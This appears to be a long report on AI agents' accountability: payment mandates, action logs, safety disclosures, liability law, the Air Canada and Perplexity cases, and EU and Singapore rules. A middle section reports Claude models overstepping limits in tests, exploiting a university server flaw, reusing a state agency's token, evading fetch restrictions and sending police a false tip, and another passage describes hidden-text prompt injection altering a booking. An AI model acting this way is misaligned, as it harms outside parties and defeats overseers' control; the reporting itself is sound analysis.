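Suppose the airline accepts AP2 and the traveller is awake. The agent asks the airline for a seat on the 8:40. The airline returns a signed offer with the flight and price, and its signature commits it to those terms. The traveller's phone displays the offer. When the traveller approves it, for example with a fingerprint, the phone adds a signature using a key stored on the device.

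The payment mandate then goes to the card network and the traveller's bank, which can consider the agent's involvement when deciding whether to approve the charge. The airline keeps the signed cart mandate. If the traveller later denies buying the seat, the airline can use the mandate to show the exact flight and price the traveller approved. If anyone had changed the price after approval, the signature would no longer match.

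At 11 p.m. nobody is available to approve the cart, so the agent relies on an intent mandate that the traveller signed earlier. The airline can check the seat against its conditions and ask the traveller to confirm if it is unsure whether the seat meets them. The mandate is weaker proof than an approved cart, because the traveller agreed to a description of a purchase without seeing this particular seat.

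An intent mandate wouldn't necessarily have prevented the $84 mistake, either. The August mandate would have had a genuine signature and a $100 limit, so the airline would have had no reason to doubt it. Software that lowers a limit therefore also has to cancel the old mandate, and a short expiry date helps if the cancellation fails. Even a valid mandate is only evidence of what the traveller agreed to, and who has to pay depends on the law.

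More than 60 organisations backed AP2 when Google announced it, including Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and Coinbase. Backing a specification takes little effort, so the list is weak evidence of how many shops accept mandates at checkout in December 2026. Competing schemes include the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in the same month as AP2, and Visa's own way of recognising agents, introduced in October 2025. A shop that wants to sell to every assistant may have to support several schemes.

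### What people can inspect today

Most users can't get a log as detailed as the one in the example. The table shows what people can inspect in five products, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Product | What the user can inspect | What an administrator or business customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Conversations with the dot; a list of scheduled tasks | In Enterprise workspaces, records of app activity, which can include requests and replies |
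| Claude Duet | Its briefs and messages, and the actions it holds for approval | — |
| Muse | The chat thread and requests for approval | — |
| Claude Managed Agents | Whatever the business customer's app shows | The session's full event history, without the model's thoughts |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | — | A register of the organisation's agents, with their permissions and activity |

Claude Managed Agents offers the most detail. Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* describes a console where developers can trace a session and inspect its tool calls and failures. The traveller can't access that console and must ask the agency for a copy of the session's history.

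Agent 365, which Microsoft announced in November 2025, is for organisations that have many agents from different makers and may not know what they all are. Agents can have their own identities in Entra, the Microsoft service that also manages employees' logins, so the records can distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. But if an employee gives a personal AI assistant their work password, the assistant's actions could look like the employee's.

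A chat thread is a poor substitute for a log because much of it is the model's own description of its work. The thread may not show, for example, whether the assistant opened a particular email. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Another six showed summaries of their reasoning but no details of tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

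### What companies disclose about safety

The Index also shows gaps in what outsiders can learn about an agent before they use it. From 95 candidates, the researchers chose the 30 that met their tests for autonomy, impact and general usefulness. They looked for 45 facts about each agent and found no information for 227 of the 1,350 (17%). Among the facts about safety, they found no information for 135 of 240 (56%).

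| Type of agent | Agents | Safety facts with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had safety reports of their own, and a report on the underlying model could miss faults like those in the software around ChatGPT Agent. The researchers found information on all eight safety topics only for Claude Code, and on just one for Manus and for the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

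These counts measure what companies publish. The Index didn't test the agents, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing would look the same as one that doesn't test at all. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The latest edition stops at the end of 2025, before Muse, dots and Duet came out, so it can't show whether those products are better documented.

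### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, someone sent a tip about an unsolved homicide through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site run by the Philadelphia police. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case." Its author recalled seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the case's page, but the page contained no description. The message also asked the police to get in touch, but the fields for a name and contact details were empty.

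Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the false homicide tip sent to Philadelphia police. In an automated test, Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though the result would have looked the same to the police either way.

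The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. They could then find the tip in the site's records, but the records didn't identify the sender as software. Only Anthropic's transcripts could connect the message to Claude.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October. Counting to 7 October, it took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Checking transcripts daily might have saved two months, while a stricter reporting deadline could have saved about a week. Better still,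 the harness could have held the form for approval before sending it.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool that it couldn't reach, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

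Anthropic described most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified every government agency involved. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, new blocking tools stopped all the described cases, though known cases are easier to stop than new ones.

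Anthropic disclosed these cases itself, which counts in its favour. They came from tests and internal use, so they don't show how often Duet or a customer's agent does something similar. But Anthropic missed the tip for ten weeks even though it had complete access to the transcripts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such reviews can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, a fourth case, from January, turned up in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in that first stage. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. A search for unauthorised access could easily miss a polite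 message that an agent submitted through a tip form, so reviewers also need a separate list of everything an agent submitted, sent or bought.

### The privacy cost of full logs

A log of everything an assistant reads partly duplicates the user's inbox. It would include the client's remark about surgery on Friday, where the client would not expect to find it. An employer might read the log, a thief might steal it, or a court might order the company to hand it over. The traveller might also delete the email while the company still has a copy in the log.

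Deleting logs quickly also makes it harder to investigate incidents later. If Anthropic had erased its test transcripts after 30 days, it could never have traced the false tip, and the record of the January break-in would have been gone long before August. But keeping test transcripts intrudes on users much less than keeping customers' email, so these cases are a good reason to retain test records for a long time and a weaker reason to store everyone's correspondence.

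A personal assistant's log could often store a reference to an email and a code computed from its text, instead of the text itself. In a dispute, the traveller could produce the email from their mailbox, and anyone could check it against the code. This fails if the traveller has deleted the email, and it doesn't work well for web pages, because they change. The harness should therefore save the price and terms shown before each purchase.

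An agent's actions are fewer than the things it reads, and usually less revealing. A company could keep the trigger, permission, action, result and versions for a year, and delete any copied text after a month unless the user reports a problem. This would make some disputes harder to settle, especially those about what the assistant overlooked. The tradeoff is reasonable because it avoids keeping a second copy of every inbox, provided the user gets a receipt for each purchase and sent message while the details are still available to check.

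## Who is liable when an assistant causes harm

An AI assistant that books the wrong flight can't be held liable for the cost, even if a log records the mistake, because it isn't a legal person. It can't own money, make a contract in its own name or be sued. The loss therefore falls on the user, the AI company, the business customer or a third party. Courts mostly have to divide it using rules written for human representatives, faulty goods and stolen bank cards.

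### Authority and ratification

The nearest comparison is agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as a secretary who books hotels for an executive. Lawyers call the secretary the agent and the executive the principal. A booking binds the executive if the secretary had actual or apparent authority to make it. Actual authority covers whatever the secretary reasonably believed the executive wanted. Apparent authority protects outsiders, so if the executive has let the secretary book rooms at one hotel for years, the hotel can hold the executive to the next booking even if the executive had privately forbidden it.

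A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. The principal has to know the important facts and accept the whole deal, including the obligation to pay. If the traveller discovers that the assistant booked a hotel without permission and then sleeps there, they have to pay for the room. Weeks of silence could also count as acceptance, so a user who doesn't want a booking should tell the hotel immediately.

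The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody expected. A standing permission looks much like a human agent's actual authority, and a saved login looks like apparent authority, but the comparison fails when something goes wrong. Software doesn't agree to the job, owe the principal loyalty or have to pay for ignoring instructions, as a human agent may.

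If an employee carelessly injures an outsider while working, the employer usually has to pay, even if the employer was careful. An AI assistant isn't an employee, so someone it harms generally has to prove that a person or company was careless, or that the product was defective.

The AI company runs the assistant, so it could in principle take the human agent's place. Companies try to prevent this. OpenAI's agreement with business customers, for example, states that neither side is the other's agent, according to Loyal Agents, a research project that collects AI companies' terms. Courts also look at how the parties behave, so the clause may not settle whether the company is an agent.

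### Contracts made by software

American law accepted automated contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of starting or answering a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms, so the traveller can't get out of a booking just by proving that they were asleep.

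The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule. Nobody can reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it binds. A traveller who set up the assistant and gave it a payment card would find it hard to argue that the booking wasn't theirs, but it would be easier for someone whose account had been taken over by a thief.

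Section 10 of UETA lets people cancel some transactions they made by mistake. Suppose the traveller types the wrong date on a hotel's website, and the site charges them without giving them a chance to check or correct it. They can cancel the booking if they promptly notify the hotel, return anything they received, and haven't benefited from the booking. The hotel's terms can't remove this right.

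That right covers an error an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's program. If the traveller's own assistant enters the wrong date, no individual has made the error, so section 10 probably doesn't help. Most booking sites also show a review page, which defeats the claim even when a person made the error. The traveller must then rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mostly helps when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. A hotel might suspect a mistake if one guest books forty rooms, but not if the guest books one room for an ordinary weeknight.

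### Disputed charges

A user who can't get a refund from the hotel may ask the bank to reverse the charge. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a charge counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An assistant that already has permission to use the card will often have at least apparent authority, so the $50 limit often won't apply.

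The rules for debit cards and bank transfers are even less helpful. Under their official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative is liable for everything the relative spends, even beyond what they agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. If banks treat assistants the same way, the traveller who had lowered the limit to $50 would still owe the $84 fare. The rules refer to a "person", so a court could decide that they don't cover software. But a bank could argue that the AI company is that person, or that the traveller made the payment using a tool, and either argument would leave the traveller liable.

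Someone whose assistant is misspending should therefore notify the bank as well as pause the assistant. Even if the bank doesn't refund the earlier payments, the user will have a much better case for a refund of any made after the bank was notified.

### Carelessness and defective products

Contract and payment rules don't help an outsider whom the assistant harms. Suppose a user connects an assistant to their home heating, and the assistant turns it off during a freezing week to save money. A pipe bursts and floods the flat below.

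The neighbour could sue the user for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. A court might ask whether the user set a minimum temperature or ignored a warning. The neighbour could also sue the AI company for careless design or under product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The design might be defective if a limit on the thermostat would have prevented the flood at little cost.

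US product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app. American courts usually don't allow product liability or negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the neighbour whose property was flooded has a much better claim than a traveller who lost $400 on a hotel.

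California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to the user of the heating assistant as well as the company that built it. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts considers it narrow but targeted.

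AB 316 is better described as narrow, because it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The neighbour still has to prove a defect or a lack of ordinary care, the general standard in California according to an analysis for the state legislature. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. Instead of arguing that the model acted by itself, an AI company could argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. That argument gets weaker each time the company publishes a report of similar behaviour.

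### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems, including those that run in the cloud. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A company can also be liable for a defect that it introduces later through an update.

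The Directive makes these things easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the assistant's log. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that one is likely. The company can try to disprove either presumption.

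An attacker's contribution to the damage also doesn't reduce a company's liability to the victim. If hidden text exploits a defect in the heating assistant, the neighbour can recover the full loss from the company, which can then pursue the attacker. The company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

However, the Directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. If an assistant permanently deletes family photos, the loss could qualify, but the loss of a business inbox wouldn't. Claims for a wasted hotel payment, or for a breach of privacy alone, depend on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

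Dots reached the European Economic Area a week before the new rules begin, so the version OpenAI launched there may fall under the 1985 directive. This probably won't matter for long, because a substantial software change counts as a new product.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's own AI involved bad advice from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

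In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, gave misleading information without taking reasonable care, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

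Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, but Business Law Today considers it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The tribunal didn't settle whether a disclaimer could protect a company, because Air Canada relied on terms in its contract but never provided a copy. A company that produced its terms might have done better.

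The travel agency is in Air Canada's position. If its assistant tells the traveller that a ticket is refundable when it isn't, the traveller can make much the same claim against the agency. Whether the agency could then recover the money from Anthropic would depend on the contract between them, which the traveller never sees.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website doesn't necessarily have to accept an assistant that a user has authorized. Amazon raised this issue in its dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account without identifying itself. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

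Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's customer accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court found the assistant's access could be illegal even if the user had allowed it, because Amazon had not authorized it.

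The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court concluded from this that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the assistant was only a tool. Perplexity therefore probably hadn't broken the hacking law.

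The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

The ruling may protect proactive assistants much less. When Muse or a dot visits a shop's website, a machine in the company's cloud can contact the site directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents carry a greater legal risk if they don't relay their traffic through the user's computer. Google's Spark can use either a remote browser or the user's own Chrome, so the legal consequences of an errand could depend on which browser it uses.

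The court also didn't decide whether Amazon has to accept agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

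Those terms can matter more than the hacking law. Ropes & Gray describes an earlier case in which hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling under that law but later lost on breach of contract. hiQ agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

The argument that users are the ones accessing Amazon protected Perplexity, but it may leave those users more exposed, since they may also be breaking Amazon's rules. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. Amazon would gain little from suing its own customers, but it could easily suspend their accounts.

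MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. That ruling was only a prediction about who would win, and the case continues.

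Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for orders that a restaurant has to handle differently, but weaker for an assistant that buys one book at the normal price through the normal checkout. For now, Amazon can block Muse without a court's help, so Muse may be unable to make a purchase there even when its user has authorised it.

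### What the companies' terms place on users

The companies' terms put nearly all of the risk on the user. The section on dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, makes users responsible for what dots do and share on their behalf, and for any transactions. Users must set clear instructions and limits, review actions and messages, watch their accounts, and report payment errors promptly to the bank. The section makes no exception for a dot that ignores its user's instructions.

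Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect a year before Duet appeared but already covered actions that Claude takes for a user. The user is responsible for "all Actions" and shouldn't rely on any of them without independently confirming that they are accurate. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

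Users also promise to cover Anthropic's costs, including lawyers' fees, if their use of the service leads to a claim against the company. If Duet sent a damaging email and the recipient sued Anthropic, the company could try to make the user pay those costs.

Meta's general terms of service have for years offered its products "as is" and limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. If the same limit applies to Muse, a free-tier user could claim no more than $100, even though Muse can spend far more in one purchase.

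These terms bind only the people who accept them, so they don't limit the flooded neighbour's claim against the AI company. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow all of its exclusions. California, for example, doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud.

European consumers have broader protection. Under EU law, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant and unfair imbalance between the parties. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and doesn't let them exclude that duty. AI companies adapt their terms to these laws. Anthropic has had separate terms for British consumers, and Loyal Agents lists a European version of OpenAI's terms of use.

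A European court might object most to the users' duty of oversight. OpenAI sells dots as assistants that work between conversations, so it can hardly expect users to review every action as it happens. The duty is more reasonable if it requires them to set sensible limits beforehand and read a summary in the morning.

### One hotel booking, four causes

Suppose the traveller has a client meeting in Boston on Thursday 17 December, but their dot books a $400 non-refundable hotel room for Thursday 10 December. The hotel refuses a refund. It can probably keep the money in nearly all such cases, because the booking came from the traveller's account, is valid, and gave the hotel no reason to suspect a mistake. The traveller would then have to seek compensation from someone else.

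If the traveller approved the booking in a prompt that clearly showed 10 December, the traveller pays. The bank will treat the charge as authorised, and OpenAI can point to the approval. It makes little difference that the dot suggested the date, because the prompt gave the traveller a fair chance to correct it. The result should change if the prompt showed the 17th but the software booked the 10th, or if the prompt showed no date, because the fault would then lie in OpenAI's approval process.

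Suppose the traveller had written, "Book a hotel near my client meetings for up to $450 a night", and the dot misread the calendar and booked the wrong week. An American traveller would probably still have to pay, because they had allowed the dot to book hotels at this price and the bank has little reason to refund them. They could argue that they never gave permission to book the wrong week, but OpenAI's terms make them responsible for the dot's transactions. A British traveller has a better argument, because misreading a clear calendar entry may fall short of reasonable care and skill.

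Hidden text makes the outcome less certain. Suppose someone adds a line in white type to an email, telling AI assistants that the meeting is on 10 December. That person is the obvious one to blame. If the hotel did it to sell a room, the traveller can cancel the contract for fraud. If an unknown attacker did it, the traveller probably bears the loss at first. The traveller could tell the bank that they never agreed to the payment and got nothing from it, but the attacker never held the card, and the dot had permission to use it.

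The traveller's claim against OpenAI would depend on what precautions the company took. Companies know that prompt injection happens, so OpenAI couldn't call the attack unforeseeable. It could argue that no known defence stops every attack and that it warned users. A court would probably be more sympathetic to the traveller if the injected line was crude and a standard filter would have caught it.

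The traveller's claim is strongest if the dot broke an explicit rule, such as one requiring it to ask before making any non-refundable booking. A human travel agent who ignored that instruction would normally have to reimburse the client. OpenAI also designed dots to ask before bookings, so the traveller could argue that the product didn't work as the company described. Depending on where they live, they could claim for breach of contract or under laws against misleading consumers. OpenAI should pay in this case, although its lawyers would cite the terms, and many people would give up rather than spend weeks on a $400 claim.

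| Cause | Who probably pays | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller approved the date | Traveller | A prompt that hid or misstated the date |
| A standing permission covered hotel bookings | Traveller in the US; possibly OpenAI in Britain | Proof of a careless error by the dot |
| Hidden text changed the date | Traveller at first, unless someone can trace the attacker | A hotel that planted the text, or weak protection by OpenAI |
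| The dot broke an explicit rule | OpenAI, if the traveller pursues the claim | A vague rule, or a traveller who kept the booking |

If the travel agency's assistant had made the booking, the traveller would claim against the agency instead. The agency chose the instructions and approval settings, and the traveller paid it for the service. If the assistant broke a rule, the agency would probably have to refund the traveller even if Anthropic's software was at fault.

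### Who should bear the loss

People who would leave most losses with users point out that users choose the task, set the limits and enjoy the benefits. The traveller knows when the meeting is and can quickly check the date. If someone else always paid, users would have less reason to check the assistant's work.

This argument is convincing when the assistant shows users a clear approval prompt, but much less so when it works overnight. Users can't inspect the model or test its software. Even when they get prompts, their attention fades, as it did among Anthropic's paid testers. Making users pay for mistakes they were unlikely to catch won't prevent many mistakes.

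The AI company can prevent far more errors than any one user can, because one correction to how the model reads dates reaches every user. The company can also spread the cost of errors across all bookings. If one booking in 500 went wrong and the average loss was $400, full refunds would cost 80 cents per booking. Having to pay those refunds would give the company more reason to find the error quickly than if it could leave the loss with users.

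Strict liability would make the company pay for the results of users' bad instructions. A user who wrote "book something nice in Boston" could demand a refund for any hotel they disliked. Companies might respond by raising prices or asking for approval so often that users stopped reading the prompts. Strict liability could also discourage people who publish free agents such as OpenClaw, since they have no subscribers to share the cost. These are good reasons to limit the company's liability to identifiable failures, such as a broken rule, but not to excuse it from those failures.

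A business customer of the AI company, such as a travel agency, deals directly with the person who suffered the loss. The agency picks the tools, decides which actions need approval and profits from the sale, and its customers know to complain to it. Moffatt supports holding the agency liable first. However, a small agency can't examine Anthropic's model or stop a faulty update to a hosted harness, and a single night of errors could bankrupt it. It should therefore be able to recover from the AI company what it paid the customer when the AI company was at fault. Today, whether it can do so depends mostly on a contract that the AI company wrote.

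AI companies already accept some liability of this kind when it helps them sell to businesses. OpenAI promises to cover certain claims against its business customers if ChatGPT's output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. Among other exceptions, the promise doesn't apply if the customer ignored or disabled OpenAI's safety features. OpenAI could similarly promise to refund users when an agent makes a booking that breaks a saved rule, unless the user had switched off the relevant check.

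A shared scheme would pay the victim before anyone settles who was to blame. The user might bear the first $50 of a loss, the AI company the next few thousand dollars, and an insurer anything above that. This would suit a loss such as a $400 hotel booking, because arguing about the cause could easily cost more than the room. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for damage caused by robots, but the EU never adopted either.

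Hosted agents are hard to insure because one faulty update could make a million assistants book the wrong date at once. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same night. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. An insurance scheme would probably need a cap on each claim and a reserve funded by the AI companies.

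It would also need a clear rule about which losses qualify. Refunds for broken rules and hidden instructions should come first, because both can often be proved from the log and the user could have done little to prevent them. Users would remain responsible for dates and prices they had clearly approved. Injured outsiders should be able to claim directly from the AI company or the business customer, since they never chose the assistant and have no log to consult.

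## What regulators require before harm occurs

Compensation does little for someone whose medical history an assistant has already leaked, so regulators also try to make companies prevent such failures. Most of what they have written specifically about agents is voluntary. The binding rules mostly come from broader laws on AI, consumer protection and personal data, which predate dots and Muse.

### Developer, deployer and user

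*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023 by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, set out an early version of the division of duties that much official guidance now uses. It assigned duties to three parties. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds and runs the system around it, including its instructions, tools and screens. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal.

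Meta is both the developer and the deployer of Muse. If a travel agency builds its assistant on Anthropic's platform, Anthropic is the developer, but both companies are deployers, because Anthropic runs the loop and the agency writes the instructions. The paper treats OpenAI's hosted platform at the time the same way. It doesn't settle how two companies that share a role should divide its duties.

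In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have denied the assistant access to their money, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent. Since each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper, Shavit (2024) warned that nobody may then feel obliged to fix the problem.

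The researchers' answer was to agree on basic practices for each party in advance, so that after an accident people can ask who failed to follow them. They proposed seven:

- test the agent on the intended task
- restrict its actions and require approval for important ones
- give it cautious default behaviour
- show the user what it is doing
- monitor it automatically
- make it traceable to a person
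- make sure someone can stop it

Approval and automatic monitoring are now common in products. For example, Duet has to stop for approval before it sends or pays, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use a second model to check their coding agents' actions. Traceability is less common, although ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. The paper also recommends giving users a record of everything the agent has done, but most users still get only a chat thread.

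Stopping an agent partway through a task is a problem that is only partly solved. The paper describes an agent interrupted after sending two of five meeting invitations. It suggests that the agent prepare for this beforehand, for example with a script that tells those two people the meeting may not happen, but pausing a dot doesn't send any such notice.

The seven practices don't cover defences against prompt injection, which the researchers expected to need practices of its own. They also asked how to keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests this is still a problem.

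### How the EU AI Act reaches an assistant

Dots became available in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, on 2 December 2026. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, has no separate category for agents. It can still apply to a general-purpose assistant because of the model it runs on, its contact with people, or what someone uses it for.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses but left the duties on models in place.

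| Part of the Act | Applies from | Effect on dots |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | OpenAI must document the model and manage severe risks |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Matters when a dot deals directly with someone |
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 | Matters if, for example, an employer uses a dot to rank job applicants |
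| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 | Rarely relevant |

A company that offers a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, it must also test for and reduce "systemic risks", protect the model against attackers, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so GPT-6 Astra very likely belongs in it.

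A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's safety and security measures under that Code. These duties concern severe, widespread harm, so they have little bearing on ordinary mistakes such as a dot booking the wrong hotel.

The transparency rule is more relevant to everyday errands. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Suppose the traveller's client is in Berlin. If a dot writes from its own address and handles the replies, the client should learn that it is software. If the traveller approves each email and the dot sends it from the traveller's account, OpenAI could argue that the client is dealing with the traveller. An email that the dot writes and sends overnight under a standing permission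 is harder to classify. The client would have good reason to want to know that software wrote it, because nobody read it before it went out.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include hiring, managing workers, and deciding who gets credit or public benefits. A system used for these purposes must keep automatic logs, and a person must be able to oversee, override and stop it. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Organisations that use such a system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

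Booking flights and reading personal email aren't on the list. An employer that uses a dot to rank job applicants would make it a high-risk system, and could take on the maker's duties as well as the user's. The Act also uses "deployer" differently from OpenAI's researchers, to mean the person or organisation using the system for professional purposes. Here that would be the employer rather than OpenAI.

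For ordinary errands, the Act doesn't require a dot to ask before it pays, offer a stop button or give its user a log. European users depend on OpenAI's design and on other laws for these protections, including the data-protection rules on what the company may do with a connected inbox.

### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's government wrote its guidance specifically for agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as the first of its kind. It applies to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

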